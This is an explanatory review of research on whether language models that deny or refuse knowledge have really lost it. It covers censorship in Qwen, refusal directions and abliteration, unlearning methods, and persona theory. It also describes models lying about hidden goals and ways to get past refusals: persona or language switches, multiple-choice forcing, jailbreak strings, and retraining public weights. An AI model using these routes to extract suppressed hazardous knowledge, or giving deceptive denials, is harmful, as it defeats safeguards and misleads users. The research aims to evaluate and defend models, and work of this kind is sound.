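# Knowledge a language model denies as an assistant and reveals as another character

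## What a denial could mean: removal, suppression or a character's silence

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat systems built on these models often answer that they do not know something or cannot discuss it. The same model will sometimes give the information when a user rewords the question, switches to another language or asks for an answer in someone else's voice. This matters for privacy, copyright and the control of dangerous knowledge, because developers can stop a model from producing a fact without removing the fact from the model.

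In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, how Liu Xiaobo's relatives and associates fared after he won the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison. They print three of the model's answers to this same question. One says that the government gave his family no special treatment, and it contradicts 14 facts on the researchers' checklist. Another says that China treats the relatives of lawbreakers according to law, and it matches nothing on the list. The third describes surveillance of the family and pressure on friends who spoke out, and it matches 10 facts and contradicts none.

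Researchers asked Qwen3-32B 90 questions, ten times each, on subjects that Chinese developers train their models to censor. Of its responses, 36.6% contradicted at least one established fact and 6.4% were outright refusals. The researchers had selected these questions from a set of 960 because the model scored worst on them. Its occasional good answers matter more here than the rates, because a model that had never learned the facts could hardly produce ten of them by luck. The false answers therefore need some explanation other than ignorance.

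### Why "I don't know" is a trained output

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. The prompt is the text the model receives. It includes the user's question, any earlier conversation and often a system prompt, which is a standing instruction from whoever runs the service. The model uses the prompt and the weights to compute activations, which are temporary internal numbers that change with every input. It then uses the activations to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software draws one token, usually at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Because of this randomness, Qwen3 can give three different answers to the same question.

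Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, acquiring most of its factual knowledge and the ability to imitate almost any kind of writer. In post-training, developers use a much smaller body of examples and ratings to turn this general imitator into a chat product. They teach it a fixed layout of turns and a default character, the Assistant, for its side of the conversation. A persona is any character that the model's text can express, so the Assistant is one persona and an imagined historian is another. The user is also a persona, since the model can continue the user's lines too.

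A language model produces the sentence "I don't know" the same way it produces any other sentence, without a separate mechanism that first searches the weights for the fact. Training has made those words probable after certain prompts. Those prompts may match real gaps in the model's knowledge, in which case the denial is informative, but developers can also train the model to give the same answer whenever a prompt involves a particular subject, person's name or date. Readers can't tell from the wording alone which of these happened.

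### Ignorance, denial, refusal and false assertion

A model is truly ignorant of a fact when its weights do not encode it. In a denial, the model says that it does not know or does not have a piece of information, which is accurate only if the model is ignorant of it. In a refusal, the model says that it will not give the information, which leaves open whether it has it. In a false assertion, the model says something untrue in place of the fact, as in two of the three answers about Liu Xiaobo's family.

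A model's actual reply can fit more than one of these explanations. In a transcript printed by *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), the smaller Qwen3-8B was asked about the significance of June 4th, 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square killings, and answered that it "cannot provide information on this topic". "Cannot" could mean that the model lacks the information or that its rules forbid the subject. Some refusals are more explicit. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), a study of how Qwen writes about Taiwan and other sensitive subjects, records Chinese-language replies that cite a ban on discussing politics, religion, pornography and violence, without stating whether the model has the information.

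The same study shows why refusal and false assertion need separate names. It compared the original Qwen with an "abliterated" version, from which somebody had erased the internal direction associated with refusing. The refusals disappeared, but the official phrase calling Taiwan an inalienable part of China, or a close variant, still appeared in 115 answers, compared with 166 of 243 before the change. An evaluator who counted only refusals would have missed the remaining censorship.

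It is harder to tell whether a given denial is accurate, because true and false denials can be worded identically. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have the goal, so only that model was lying, but the transcripts alone gave no way to tell which. A classifier that used the models' activations, with their written reasoning removed, separated the two sets of denials almost perfectly (99.5% on a scale where guessing scores 50%).

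To call such a statement a lie one has to say what it is for a model to believe something, and Hollinsworth and colleagues concede that this is difficult in general. They settle for a working definition. A knowing falsehood is a statement that the model believes to be false, and any one of three grounds will do for attributing the belief:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for the fact, such as the output of a search tool.
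- The prompt contains some pressure that should push the model towards the false statement, and the model gives the true one with high probability once a tester removes that pressure and changes as little else as possible.
- The model performed well in training on material that it could not have predicted without absorbing the fact.

Useful evidence that a model has knowledge it denies usually comes from removing the pressure to deny it. Changing the speaker or the wording of a question is an attempt to do this, though the change is seldom as small as the definition requires.

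### Three explanations and what they predict

Suppose a model denies a fact that it once produced, or that its training text certainly contained. Three explanations are worth keeping apart.

Removal means that the weights no longer encode the fact in any recoverable form. This is the aim of unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on chosen material.

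Suppression means that the weights still encode the fact but training stops the model from expressing it, whichever persona is speaking. The block may be general or cover only certain wordings or languages. Much of what developers call unlearning may be suppression. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) argue that recent techniques often work by injecting incorrect or irrelevant information. This doesn't remove the original knowledge, which probing questions can often still elicit.

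In persona-bound denial, the weights still encode the fact, and the model withholds it only when speaking as a particular character, most often the Assistant. On this account, post-training taught the model what the Assistant would say about a subject and left what other characters would say largely unchanged.

The explanations make different predictions about recovery, which means obtaining the denied fact by changing the prompt, the activations or the weights without supplying the fact. In the table, "no recovery" means that the model answers correctly no more often than a model that was never trained on the material.

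| Explanation | A different persona answers | The question comes in another language or wording | Researchers alter the activations | Researchers fine-tune the weights on unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | No recovery | No recovery | No recovery | No recovery |
| Suppression | The denial persists | The fact returns if the block covers only some wordings or languages | The fact can return if the change disables the block | The fact can return if the new training wears down the block |
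| Persona-bound denial | The fact returns | The denial persists while the same character is speaking | The fact can return if the change weakens the hold of the character | The fact can return if the new training alters the character |

Suppression and persona-bound denial are much harder to tell from each other than from removal. Under both, the model can recover the fact after an intervention on its activations or after some unrelated training. Such a recovery shows that the fact was still in the model but gives little evidence of why the model denied it. For example, Casademunt and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen3 model on general examples of honesty that had nothing to do with China, which raised the share of checklist facts it produced over ten answers from 26% to 73%. This result rules out removal for the recovered facts but is compatible with both other explanations.

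The persona column is less decisive than it looks, because a request to answer as a historian or a novelist also changes the wording, length and often the layout of the prompt. If a block responds to the usual form of a chat question, almost any unusual prompt may get past it, and the experimenter will wrongly credit the character. In the Qwen3 work, filling the prompt with earlier exchanges of ordinary chat noticeably raised the honesty of the answers that followed, even though the Assistant was still speaking. Changing the language can lead to the opposite mistake, where the experimenter credits the new wording although the character has changed too, since a model may have learned a somewhat different Assistant in Hindi from the one it learned in English.

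A better test keeps the question the same and changes only the speaker's name. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes such a test. The experimenters trained Qwen3-32B on artificial documents stating that Qwen3 holds a certain belief and that the belief is false. They then questioned the model under system prompts that named it either as Qwen3 or as another AI assistant, such as Claude. The other assistants served as the control because they share almost everything with Qwen3 except the name. According to the post's summary of results, the model acted as though it held the belief only when the prompt named it as Qwen3, and the effect was smaller for beliefs that would harm the user. This is indirect evidence, because the experimenters planted a false belief, whereas a persona-bound denial withholds a true one. It does show that training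 can attach an output to one named character and not to the model's other characters.

A model can fit more than one row, and the explanation can differ from one fact to the next. Removal may have worked for one detail and failed for another, and a developer may have applied unlearning to a model whose Assistant already avoided the subject.

### Residual access

So far recovery has been a yes-or-no matter, but unlearning usually leaves a fact somewhat less likely to appear, and an evaluator needs to say how much less. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, use a measure that compares three versions of a model. One is the model before unlearning, which has trained on everything. Another is the model after unlearning. The last is a retain-only reference model, which trained without the forget set (the examples that the unlearning method must make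 the model forget) and so shows what real absence looks like. Residual access is then

R = (p_U − p_O) / (p_FT − p_O)

Here p is the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, with p_U for the unlearned model, p_O for the retain-only reference and p_FT for the model before unlearning. To obtain p, the tester feeds in the correct answer token by token, records the probability the model assigned to each token, and adjusts for the answer's length. The score is 0 if the unlearned model does no better than one that was never trained on the material, and 1 if unlearning had no effect.

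The reference matters because p_O is rarely zero. Asked for the full name of an author born in Baku, a model that was never trained on text about the author will still assign more probability to Azerbaijani names, and some to the right one. Without the reference, an evaluator would count that guesswork as leftover knowledge.

In an invented example, a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 before unlearning and the reference gives it 0.10, in both English and Hindi, so the original advantage is 0.80. After unlearning with English examples, the probability in English falls to 0.14, and the share of the advantage that remains is R = (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.05. A test in English alone would correctly find that 95% of the advantage had gone. In Hindi the probability is still 0.70, so R = (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.75. The mean of the two, 0.40, describes neither language and hides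 the fact that users can still get the answer by asking in Hindi. Skow and colleagues therefore report the worst language as well as the mean. The formula isn't specific to languages and would work equally well for the same question put to two personas.

R is unstable where the original model barely knew the answer. With p_FT at 0.12 and p_O at 0.10, a shift of 0.01 in the unlearned model moves R by half its range. R can also fall below zero, which is odd for forgetting. One method that Skow and colleagues tested, applied in one language and measured in others, pushed the correct answer below the reference by about 10% of the original advantage on average. A student who scores well under chance on a multiple-choice test probably knows something, and the same may be true of a model that gives the right answer a lower probability than an ignorant model would, though general damage to the model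 can also produce low scores. The tester also needs to know the correct answer to measure its probability. A high R means that the model favours the answer when someone presents it, which is close to, but not the same as, a stranger being able to get it with an open question. Skow and colleagues also let their models answer freely and had another model check the text for leaks.

The larger limitation is the need for a reference model. Skow and colleagues could train one for each of their models because they had added the material themselves, much of it profiles of fictitious authors, in a short extra round of training. For knowledge that entered during pre-training, a reference would require a second pre-training run without the material, which is usually too expensive. Nobody has published a version of Qwen3 trained without text about Liu Xiaobo. Casademunt and colleagues had an uncensored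 model as an upper bound, whose answers mentioned 82% of the checklist facts, but no model without the knowledge to provide a lower bound.

### Why success and failure count differently

If a fact has been removed from a model, no method can recover it. One verified recovery therefore shows that the fact was not removed, however contrived the method, but a failed attempt shows only that the method used did not work.

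A recovered answer counts as verified only if it is correct, comes from the model and not from hints in the prompt or the new training data, and appears more often than guessing would explain. The Liu Xiaobo transcripts show how easily an answer can fail the first condition. Under various methods, Qwen3-32B describes the surveillance of his wife, but only some answers correctly call her Liu Xia. Others call her Zhang Lili, Wang Jie or Zhu Yu. In those answers the model recovered the broad fact but made up the name, and a reader without the checklist could not have told the true detail from the invented one.

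The same experiments show how a failure to elicit hidden knowledge can mislead. Casademunt and colleagues had Qwen3-32B continue the user's side of the conversation, a technique that had exposed hidden knowledge in other models. Over ten answers it produced 54% of the checklist facts, fewer than the 69% produced by asking directly. Other methods drew about 85% from the same weights. A tester who had only the first technique would have got a negative result and had no way to tell that it was wrong. A failure is somewhat stronger evidence when the same method recovers comparable facts from a model known to be hiding them, because the tester then at least knows that the method can work.

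## How training can produce a denial and leave the fact in place

To stop a chat model from giving out a fact, developers can train it to refuse, train it to give a different answer, or disrupt the computation that leads from the question to the answer. Any of these can keep the fact out of ordinary conversations without removing it from the weights, and the training procedures seldom include a test for whether it is still there.

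### Refusal training

To teach refusal, developers train a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, until a refusal becomes the likely continuation. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for what this training changes inside the model. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents a token as thousands of numbers, called activations. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. The researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This gave them a direction from the typical harmless instruction towards the typical harmful one. They repeated this at every layer and at each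 token between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, then kept the direction that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions.

Call this direction r, scaled to length one, and let x be the activations at some point in the model. Erasing the direction means replacing x with

x′ = x − (r·x) r

where r·x measures how far x extends along r. Everything at right angles to r stays as it was. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, this sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding the direction had the opposite effect. Gemma 7B, a Google model that normally lists the health benefits of yoga without trouble, now replied that it was "unable to provide information" on them because yoga could be dangerous. The researchers had not touched its weights, so the model still encoded whatever it had known about yoga a moment earlier.

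Later work has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several directions that each control refusal and barely affect one another. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), separated a direction for the harmfulness of a request from a direction for refusing it. A prompt designed to get around refusals can suppress the refusal direction while the model still represents the request as harmful.

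*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful extension for denials because it covers more than safety. It reports directions for 11 sets of prompts, some harmful, some too incomplete to answer and some asking for things the model can't do. The directions differed a good deal, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Erasing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Saying "I can't" because of a rule therefore has partly different causes inside the model from saying it because of a missing ability. Yet adding any of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate in much the same way. The replies differed mostly in phrasing, with some citing a policy and others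 asking for missing context. The reason a model gives for not answering is therefore partly a matter of style, which an experimenter can change without changing what the model knows.

A more direct way to check whether refusal training leaves knowledge in place is to ask for the same fact in a form that doesn't trigger the refusal. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a suitable test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, 3,668 of them in the release that *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes. Experts wrote questions about the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous information and left out anything they judged sensitive, so that the test could be public. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score is weaker evidence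 of danger because the model might still be unable to combine what it knows.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, put these questions to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in their original multiple-choice form and in an open form without the options. They asked Llama each open question ten times and sorted the questions by how often it refused. In multiple-choice form the refusals almost vanished, and the models chose the correct letter about as often on questions they usually refused as on questions they never refused. The instruction to answer with a letter was the part of the prompt that reduced refusals. For questions that Llama mostly refused in open form, the activations had a cosine similarity to the refusal direction of about 0.11 in that form and about 0.035 with the options and the instruction, close to the 0.03 of harmless text. The evidence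 for Qwen was much weaker, because it refused few of the questions.

The result shows that the knowledge still affected the models' choices, and that refusal training had made little or no difference to that knowledge. The models may still have been unable to answer the open questions fully, since picking one of four options is easier than writing out an answer.

### The "can't answer" default

Refusal training explains why a model won't discuss a subject, but a model that says it has no information about a person often does so for another reason. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes this reason in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these strengthen or weaken each other. They found a circuit, on by default, that makes the model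 say it has too little information to answer. If the question is about somebody well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities switch the circuit off and the model answers. The model did not recognise the name Michael Batkin, so the circuit stayed on and the model declined to name his sport. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model said that Batkin plays chess.

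The default of admitting ignorance applies to the Assistant's side of a conversation. Features that respond to a chat's layout directly activate the "can't answer" features. Without that layout, the model completed an unfinished sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball". Pre-training rewards plausible guesses, and the model learned to admit ignorance later, as one character, the Assistant. This resembles persona-bound denial, except that here the model had no fact to withhold. Trying to recover a denied fact by moving the model away from the Assistant can therefore replace a truthful admission of ignorance with an invention.

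Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found related directions in a base model, one that has only been pre-trained (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). By adjusting the same directions in the chat model made from it, they could make that model refuse questions about familiar entities or invent details about unfamiliar ones. They concluded that chat training had probably reused an existing mechanism for recognising names.

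In both accounts the mechanism responds to whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has the particular fact. Claude recognised the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy but, when asked for one of his papers, named a famous one that he did not write. The opposite error would be a false denial, in which the model has the fact but does not recognise the name. Anthropic's researchers only partly produced this error. Inhibiting the "known answer" features on the Michael Jordan question sometimes led to hesitant replies, but activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline. They also caution that their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. Still, training that weakened a model's recognition of a person's name could plausibly restore its default of declining without removing much of what it knew about that person.

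### Political censorship

The evidence on political censorship in the Qwen models comes from the finished models, not their training data, so one has to infer the training from its effects. It seems to have had at least two effects. Qwen refuses some political questions, and it answers others with false or official statements. The abliterated Qwen described earlier lost only the refusals and often kept the official wording on Taiwan. Refusal training as Arditi and colleagues describe it could account for only the refusals.

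The second looks more like the model simply learned an answer. If training makes an official sentence the most probable reply to a question about Taiwan, the model can avoid the alternatives without refusing or showing reluctance. It could have learned the sentence from examples written for post-training, or from the Chinese news and government text in pre-training, where it is a set phrase. The outputs alone are not enough to tell which. In either case, the competing facts can remain in the weights, with a lower probability of being output. This would fit the three conflicting answers about Liu Xiaobo's family.

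### What unlearning methods are tested on

Unlearning is supposed to go further than any of this. To test whether it does, researchers need to be able to recognise when the material is absent from a model. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers about matters such as birthplace, parents' jobs and books. They fine-tune a model on all 200, then use an unlearning method to try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because these authors don't appear in the pre-training text, the researchers can fine-tune another copy of the pre-trained model on only the remaining authors and use it as an exact reference for a model that never learned the others.

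Maini and colleagues compare the two models with a truth ratio. For a question q, they take the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers and divide it by the probability of a reworded correct answer:

R = average of P(wrong answer | q)^(1/length) ÷ P(reworded correct answer | q)^(1/length)

The exponents adjust for the number of tokens. A value near 0 means the model gives the true answer a much higher probability than the false ones, and a value near 1 means it gives them similar probabilities. The true answer is reworded to catch methods that suppress only the exact sentence in the training data. A statistical test compares the ratios of the unlearned model with those of the reference. The ratio doesn't depend on what the model writes, so it also works for models that always decline to answer, a case that concerned Maini and colleagues.

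WMDP, the other standard test, covers real knowledge from pre-training, which is what developers worry about. Unlike TOFU, it has no retain-only reference, so evaluators compare the score with the 25% that guessing would give. By contrast, the model learned about TOFU's fictitious authors in one short round of training shortly before unlearning began, and a method that removes such shallow knowledge may do worse on facts the model met in many documents. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) also objects that TOFU's preliminary fine-tuning already damages the model's general abilities, which makes the damage from unlearning harder to measure.

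### Pushing the answer down

Most unlearning methods adjust the weights to reduce a sum of two terms, one for the forget set and one for a retain set of material the model should keep. Fan and colleagues sort twelve of these methods into three families by how each method uses the forget set.

Methods in the first family lower the probability of the unwanted text. The simplest is gradient ascent. Training normally adjusts the weights θ to raise log π_θ(y|x), where π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x. Gradient ascent adjusts them to lower it. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the procedure keeps lowering it just as strongly after the answer has become extremely unlikely, which can leave the model unable to write coherent text.

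Negative preference optimization, or NPO, limits the push. Its loss is

L = −(2/β) · E[ log σ( −β · log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ) ]

Here π_ref is the probability under the original model, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, β is a positive constant and E is the average over the forget set. Let ρ be the ratio π_θ/π_ref. The loss for one example simplifies to (2/β) · log(1 + ρ^β), and the force on log π_θ is 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β). At the start ρ is 1, so the force is 1, as in gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, ρ and the force both shrink. If β is 0.1 and each of an answer's 20 tokens has become ten times less likely, ρ is 10^(−20) and the force is about 0.02. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites a proof that NPO moves the model away from the original exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does.

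Neither loss specifies what the model should write instead. As the correct answer becomes less likely, other outputs must become more likely, and the forget term does not distinguish between a different birthplace, an admission of ignorance and a string of punctuation. The retain set protects ordinary text, but its influence is limited.

### Scrambling the activations

The second family interferes with the activations that the forget set produces. Its best-known member is RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, which minimises

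‖h_U(x_f) − c·u‖² + a·‖h_U(x_r) − h_0(x_r)‖²

In the first term, x_f is a passage from the forget set, h_U(x_f) is the activations it produces at one chosen layer of the model under training, u is a random vector and the number c sets its size. The squared double bars mean squared distance. Training pulls the activations for hazardous text towards a random point that carries no useful information for the later layers. In the second term, x_r is a passage from the retain set and h_0 is the activations of the frozen original model. This term keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values, and the number a sets the term's weight.

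Li and colleagues introduced the method alongside WMDP. In their first version, CUT, they in effect tried to make the model process dangerous material as a character who doesn't understand it. For a subject such as penetration testing, they recorded the model's activations for the prompt "You are a novice at" that subject, subtracted those for the matching "expert" prompt, and trained the model to shift its activations on hazardous text along the difference. A later version used the random vector instead of this difference. CUT reduced the biosecurity score of Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. CUT also unintentionally removed a good deal of the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

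To save memory, Li and colleagues updated the weights in only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it. The other layers kept their original weights, along with any facts encoded there. The low score could therefore come from damage to the model's ability to retrieve those facts when asked a question. Li and colleagues argued for a deeper change because simple classifiers trained on the activations could barely pick out the right answers, but failing to find knowledge this way doesn't prove that it is gone.

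### Training the words "I don't know"

In the third family, developers pair each question x_f in the forget set with a reply y_IDK, such as "I don't know", and train the model on the pairs. The loss, −log π_θ(y_IDK | x_f), falls as the reply becomes more probable, and it doesn't include the true answer. This training has the same form as refusal training but uses different replies. It produces a denial in the strict sense, in words the developers wrote in advance.

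Variants of this training use different objectives. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer the rejection to the real answer, without requiring one particular sentence. IDK+AP trains on the fixed rejection and adds a term that preserves normal answers to other questions. ELM trains the model to imitate its own outputs under a prompt that casts it as a novice in the dangerous subject. Like CUT, ELM has the model imitate an ignorant character, but it uses the character's words instead of activations.

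### Replacing the answer with another

"Who's Harry Potter", which Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich published in 2023, doesn't fit neatly into any of the three families. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe the method as fine-tuning a model on text about the Harry Potter books in which generic content replaces details specific to the books. To invent an example, a passage about Hogwarts might become one about a boarding school in the country. After enough of this, the model, a version of Meta's Llama 2, has learned to continue a prompt that mentions Harry with a story about an ordinary boy. Its score on a measure of how well it continued text from the books fell by 77%, but it did about as well as the original model on trivia questions.

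A later version, WHP+, applies the idea to real people. The model writes passages about unrelated individuals, then trains on them with the target's name substituted. In examples printed by Sun and colleagues, the WHP+ model said with no sign of doubt that the Italian historian Benedetto Varchi was born in New York City and that Rantzau, a village in northern Germany, was in the state of New York. It made the second error because the false biographies had linked another target's life to the United States.

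### Few unlearned models deny anything

Unlearned models more often give wrong or incoherent answers than say they don't know. In one example, Fan and colleagues put a biosecurity question from WMDP to Llama-3-8B and to two versions of it, one unlearned with NPO and the other with RMU. The original chose the correct option. Both unlearned versions chose the same wrong one, so a multiple-choice test would have scored them the same. In a free answer, the NPO model kept repeating one meaningless fragment, and the RMU model wrote that "it is not the way it is added by someone". Neither reply is a denial or a refusal, and the second is hardly coherent enough to count as a false assertion.

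The researchers then measured how often the free answers to such questions still contained the correct answer, using another model as the judge.

| Method | What training does with the forget set | Free answers that contain the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 70% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | Lowers the probability of the text | 3% |
| NPO | Lowers the probability, with fading force | 2% |
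| RMU | Pulls the activations towards a random vector | 16% |
| IDK+AP | Raises the probability of a fixed rejection | 7% |
| DPO | Makes a rejection preferable to the answer | 24% |
| ELM | Imitates the model in the role of a novice | 38% |

An NPO model that can no longer write sentences on a subject will score close to zero whether or not the facts are gone, so the lowest figures don't prove that they are. Fan and colleagues found that the NPO model gave similarly low scores to all four answer letters and its highest scores to meaningless tokens. It also did much worse than the RMU model on a general-knowledge test (46% against 60%). The methods that train a rejection were the least effective at lowering multiple-choice scores. So a model can learn to say that it doesn't know and still pick the right letter, which is what Epifantsev and colleagues saw with ordinary refusals.

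A model that has never heard of a fictitious author will usually produce a fluent guess, so incoherent answers are a poor imitation of ignorance. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) found that on TOFU, most standard unlearning methods led to answers that resembled the correct ones far less than a retrained model's guesses did, because most of the output was nonsense. An outsider comparing replies about many authors could use the nonsense to work out which ones the developer had tried to erase.

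### Obfuscation or unlearning

Sun and colleagues argue that much of this work is not really unlearning. They picture a model's knowledge as a network of links, such as the one between the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach and his birthplace, Rantzau. Gradient ascent is meant to weaken that link. A method like WHP+ instead adds links to Berlin, New York and other false birthplaces, which compete with the true one. They call this obfuscation and distinguish it from unlearning by entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. After real unlearning, the entropy should match that of a model trained without the fact, but after obfuscation it should be lower, because the probability has moved only to a limited set of false answers. A question that rules out those answers should then bring back the true one.

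Sun and colleagues tested this on ten people from Wikipedia with Llama-3.1-8B. WHP+ cut the share of correct answers to five-option questions from 74% to 37%, still well above the 20% expected from guessing. For one pair of people, the WHP+ model scored 72%, higher than the original model's 49%. On yes-or-no questions, it answered yes to every statement about the targets, true or false, so it had learned to answer yes to these names. Sun and colleagues then proposed their own method, DF-MCQ, which trains a model on multiple-choice questions about the target until it gives every option the same probability. Their model scored 19% on the five-option questions and answered 93% of open-ended questions by saying it had no information, compared with 9% for WHP+ and none for NPO.

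The argument against obfuscation is stronger than the evidence that DF-MCQ avoids it. The method trains directly on multiple-choice questions, so a flat score on new ones is close to what the model was trained to produce and may not mean that the link is gone. The 93% isn't independent evidence either, because the researchers adjusted the learning rate until the model replied that it had no information. Forced to answer yes or no, the DF-MCQ model accepted 78% of true statements about the targets, compared with 58% and 66% of false ones in two sets. Some preference for the truth may have survived, though the test had only 23 true statements and a name alone can hint at a nationality. If the training mainly made the names unfamiliar, the "can't answer" default could also explain the model's denials, and tests of its outputs can't distinguish that from removal. Sun and colleagues see no clear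 boundary between obfuscation and removal, since enough false information would eventually overwhelm the true link.

In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) try to measure whether a model has forgotten a person or has only stopped naming them. They record how often the model names the person, and how much probability it gives to associated words in the first ten steps of a reply, compared with the original model. If the model avoids the name while the associated words become more probable than before, they count it as obfuscation. Their own method passed this test on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model named the targets in only 3% of replies, but the associated words had become 11 times as probable. This test is more informative than a refusal rate, but it still uses output probabilities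 as a stand-in for what the weights encode. The researchers present a good result as a sign that traces of the knowledge have weakened, without guaranteeing that it has been deleted.

Ren and colleagues respond to the dispute by dividing unlearning methods according to their purpose. Some are meant to remove knowledge, and others are meant only to restrict the output, even if the knowledge remains. Someone who invokes the European right to erasure may be entitled to removal, while a company that wants its chatbot to stop helping with weapons may need only restriction. On this view, a restriction method is not flawed just because the knowledge is still there.

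The reply is fair as long as the developer controls the model. If users can reach it only through the company's servers, reducing access to the knowledge makes misuse harder, and the company can add other safeguards. Once the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model to remove a restriction on its output. Researchers also sometimes disagree about what a method is meant to do. Ren and colleagues list RMU among the methods that only restrict output, whereas Li and colleagues presented its first version as a way to remove hazardous knowledge, so that a user who got past the model's refusals would not find it.

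## Answers given by characters other than the assistant

Developers train a chat model mainly on what the Assistant says and seldom correct what the model writes as other characters, such as a novelist, a historian or the user. It is therefore plausible that a model would deny knowledge as the Assistant but reveal it as another character, and experiments have found signs of this in some models and for some facts.

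### The Assistant as a character with an author

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), gives the fullest statement of the theory behind these experiments. On this account, a model learns in pre-training to imitate many kinds of people, fictional characters and machines, which requires it to take account of what each of them believes, wants and is likely to say. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chat product behaves. The model is something like an author, with the Assistant as one of its characters. Marks and colleagues do not claim to have originated the idea, which others had been discussing since at least 2022.

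In their example, a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may share the mistake, and the line alone doesn't show which. Similarly, when the Assistant says "I don't know", the model writing the Assistant may or may not know the answer. One way to find out is to have the model write a different character who would know it.

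Much of the evidence for the theory comes from narrow training that has broad effects. For example, models trained to insert security flaws into code start to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. The effect disappears if the user in the training examples asks for flawed code. On the persona account, each example is evidence about the sort of character who would write it, and someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways. A 2023 experiment is more relevant to denials. Researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without showing it any German responses. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German.

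The theory also predicts that training the Assistant to make false denials would produce a character that is more willing to lie in general. For example, a developer who wants a model to keep its system prompt confidential could train the Assistant to say that it can't share the prompt, or to deny having one. Marks and colleagues expect the second kind of training to have this effect, but they report no experiment on it.

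Some behaviour fits the theory poorly. Automated searches have found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with requests they normally refuse, and it is hard to imagine a character whom such a string would persuade. Marks and colleagues suggest that the strings exploit faults in the model and corrupt its portrayal of the Assistant, much as getting an author drunk might change how a character behaves. This is plausible, but it weakens the inference that a fact recovered with an odd prompt came from another character, because the prompt may instead have corrupted the portrayal of the Assistant.

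### How firmly a model stays in character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the Assistant with other characters in the activations of three chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five system prompts. For each role, they averaged the activations from the answers in which the model had taken on the role, which gave one point per role. The direction in which these points varied most was nearly the same in all three models. Reviewers, consultants and evaluators were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The ordinary Assistant was almost at the extreme of the professional end.

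The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's average activations minus the average over the roles. Pushing activations along this axis changed who the model claimed to be. When Qwen3-32B was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, Alibaba. After a push away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Pushing base models towards the Assistant end led them to complete sentences about their job with supportive professions such as therapist or consultant. Post-training therefore seems to have built the Assistant largely from human characters that the model could already write.

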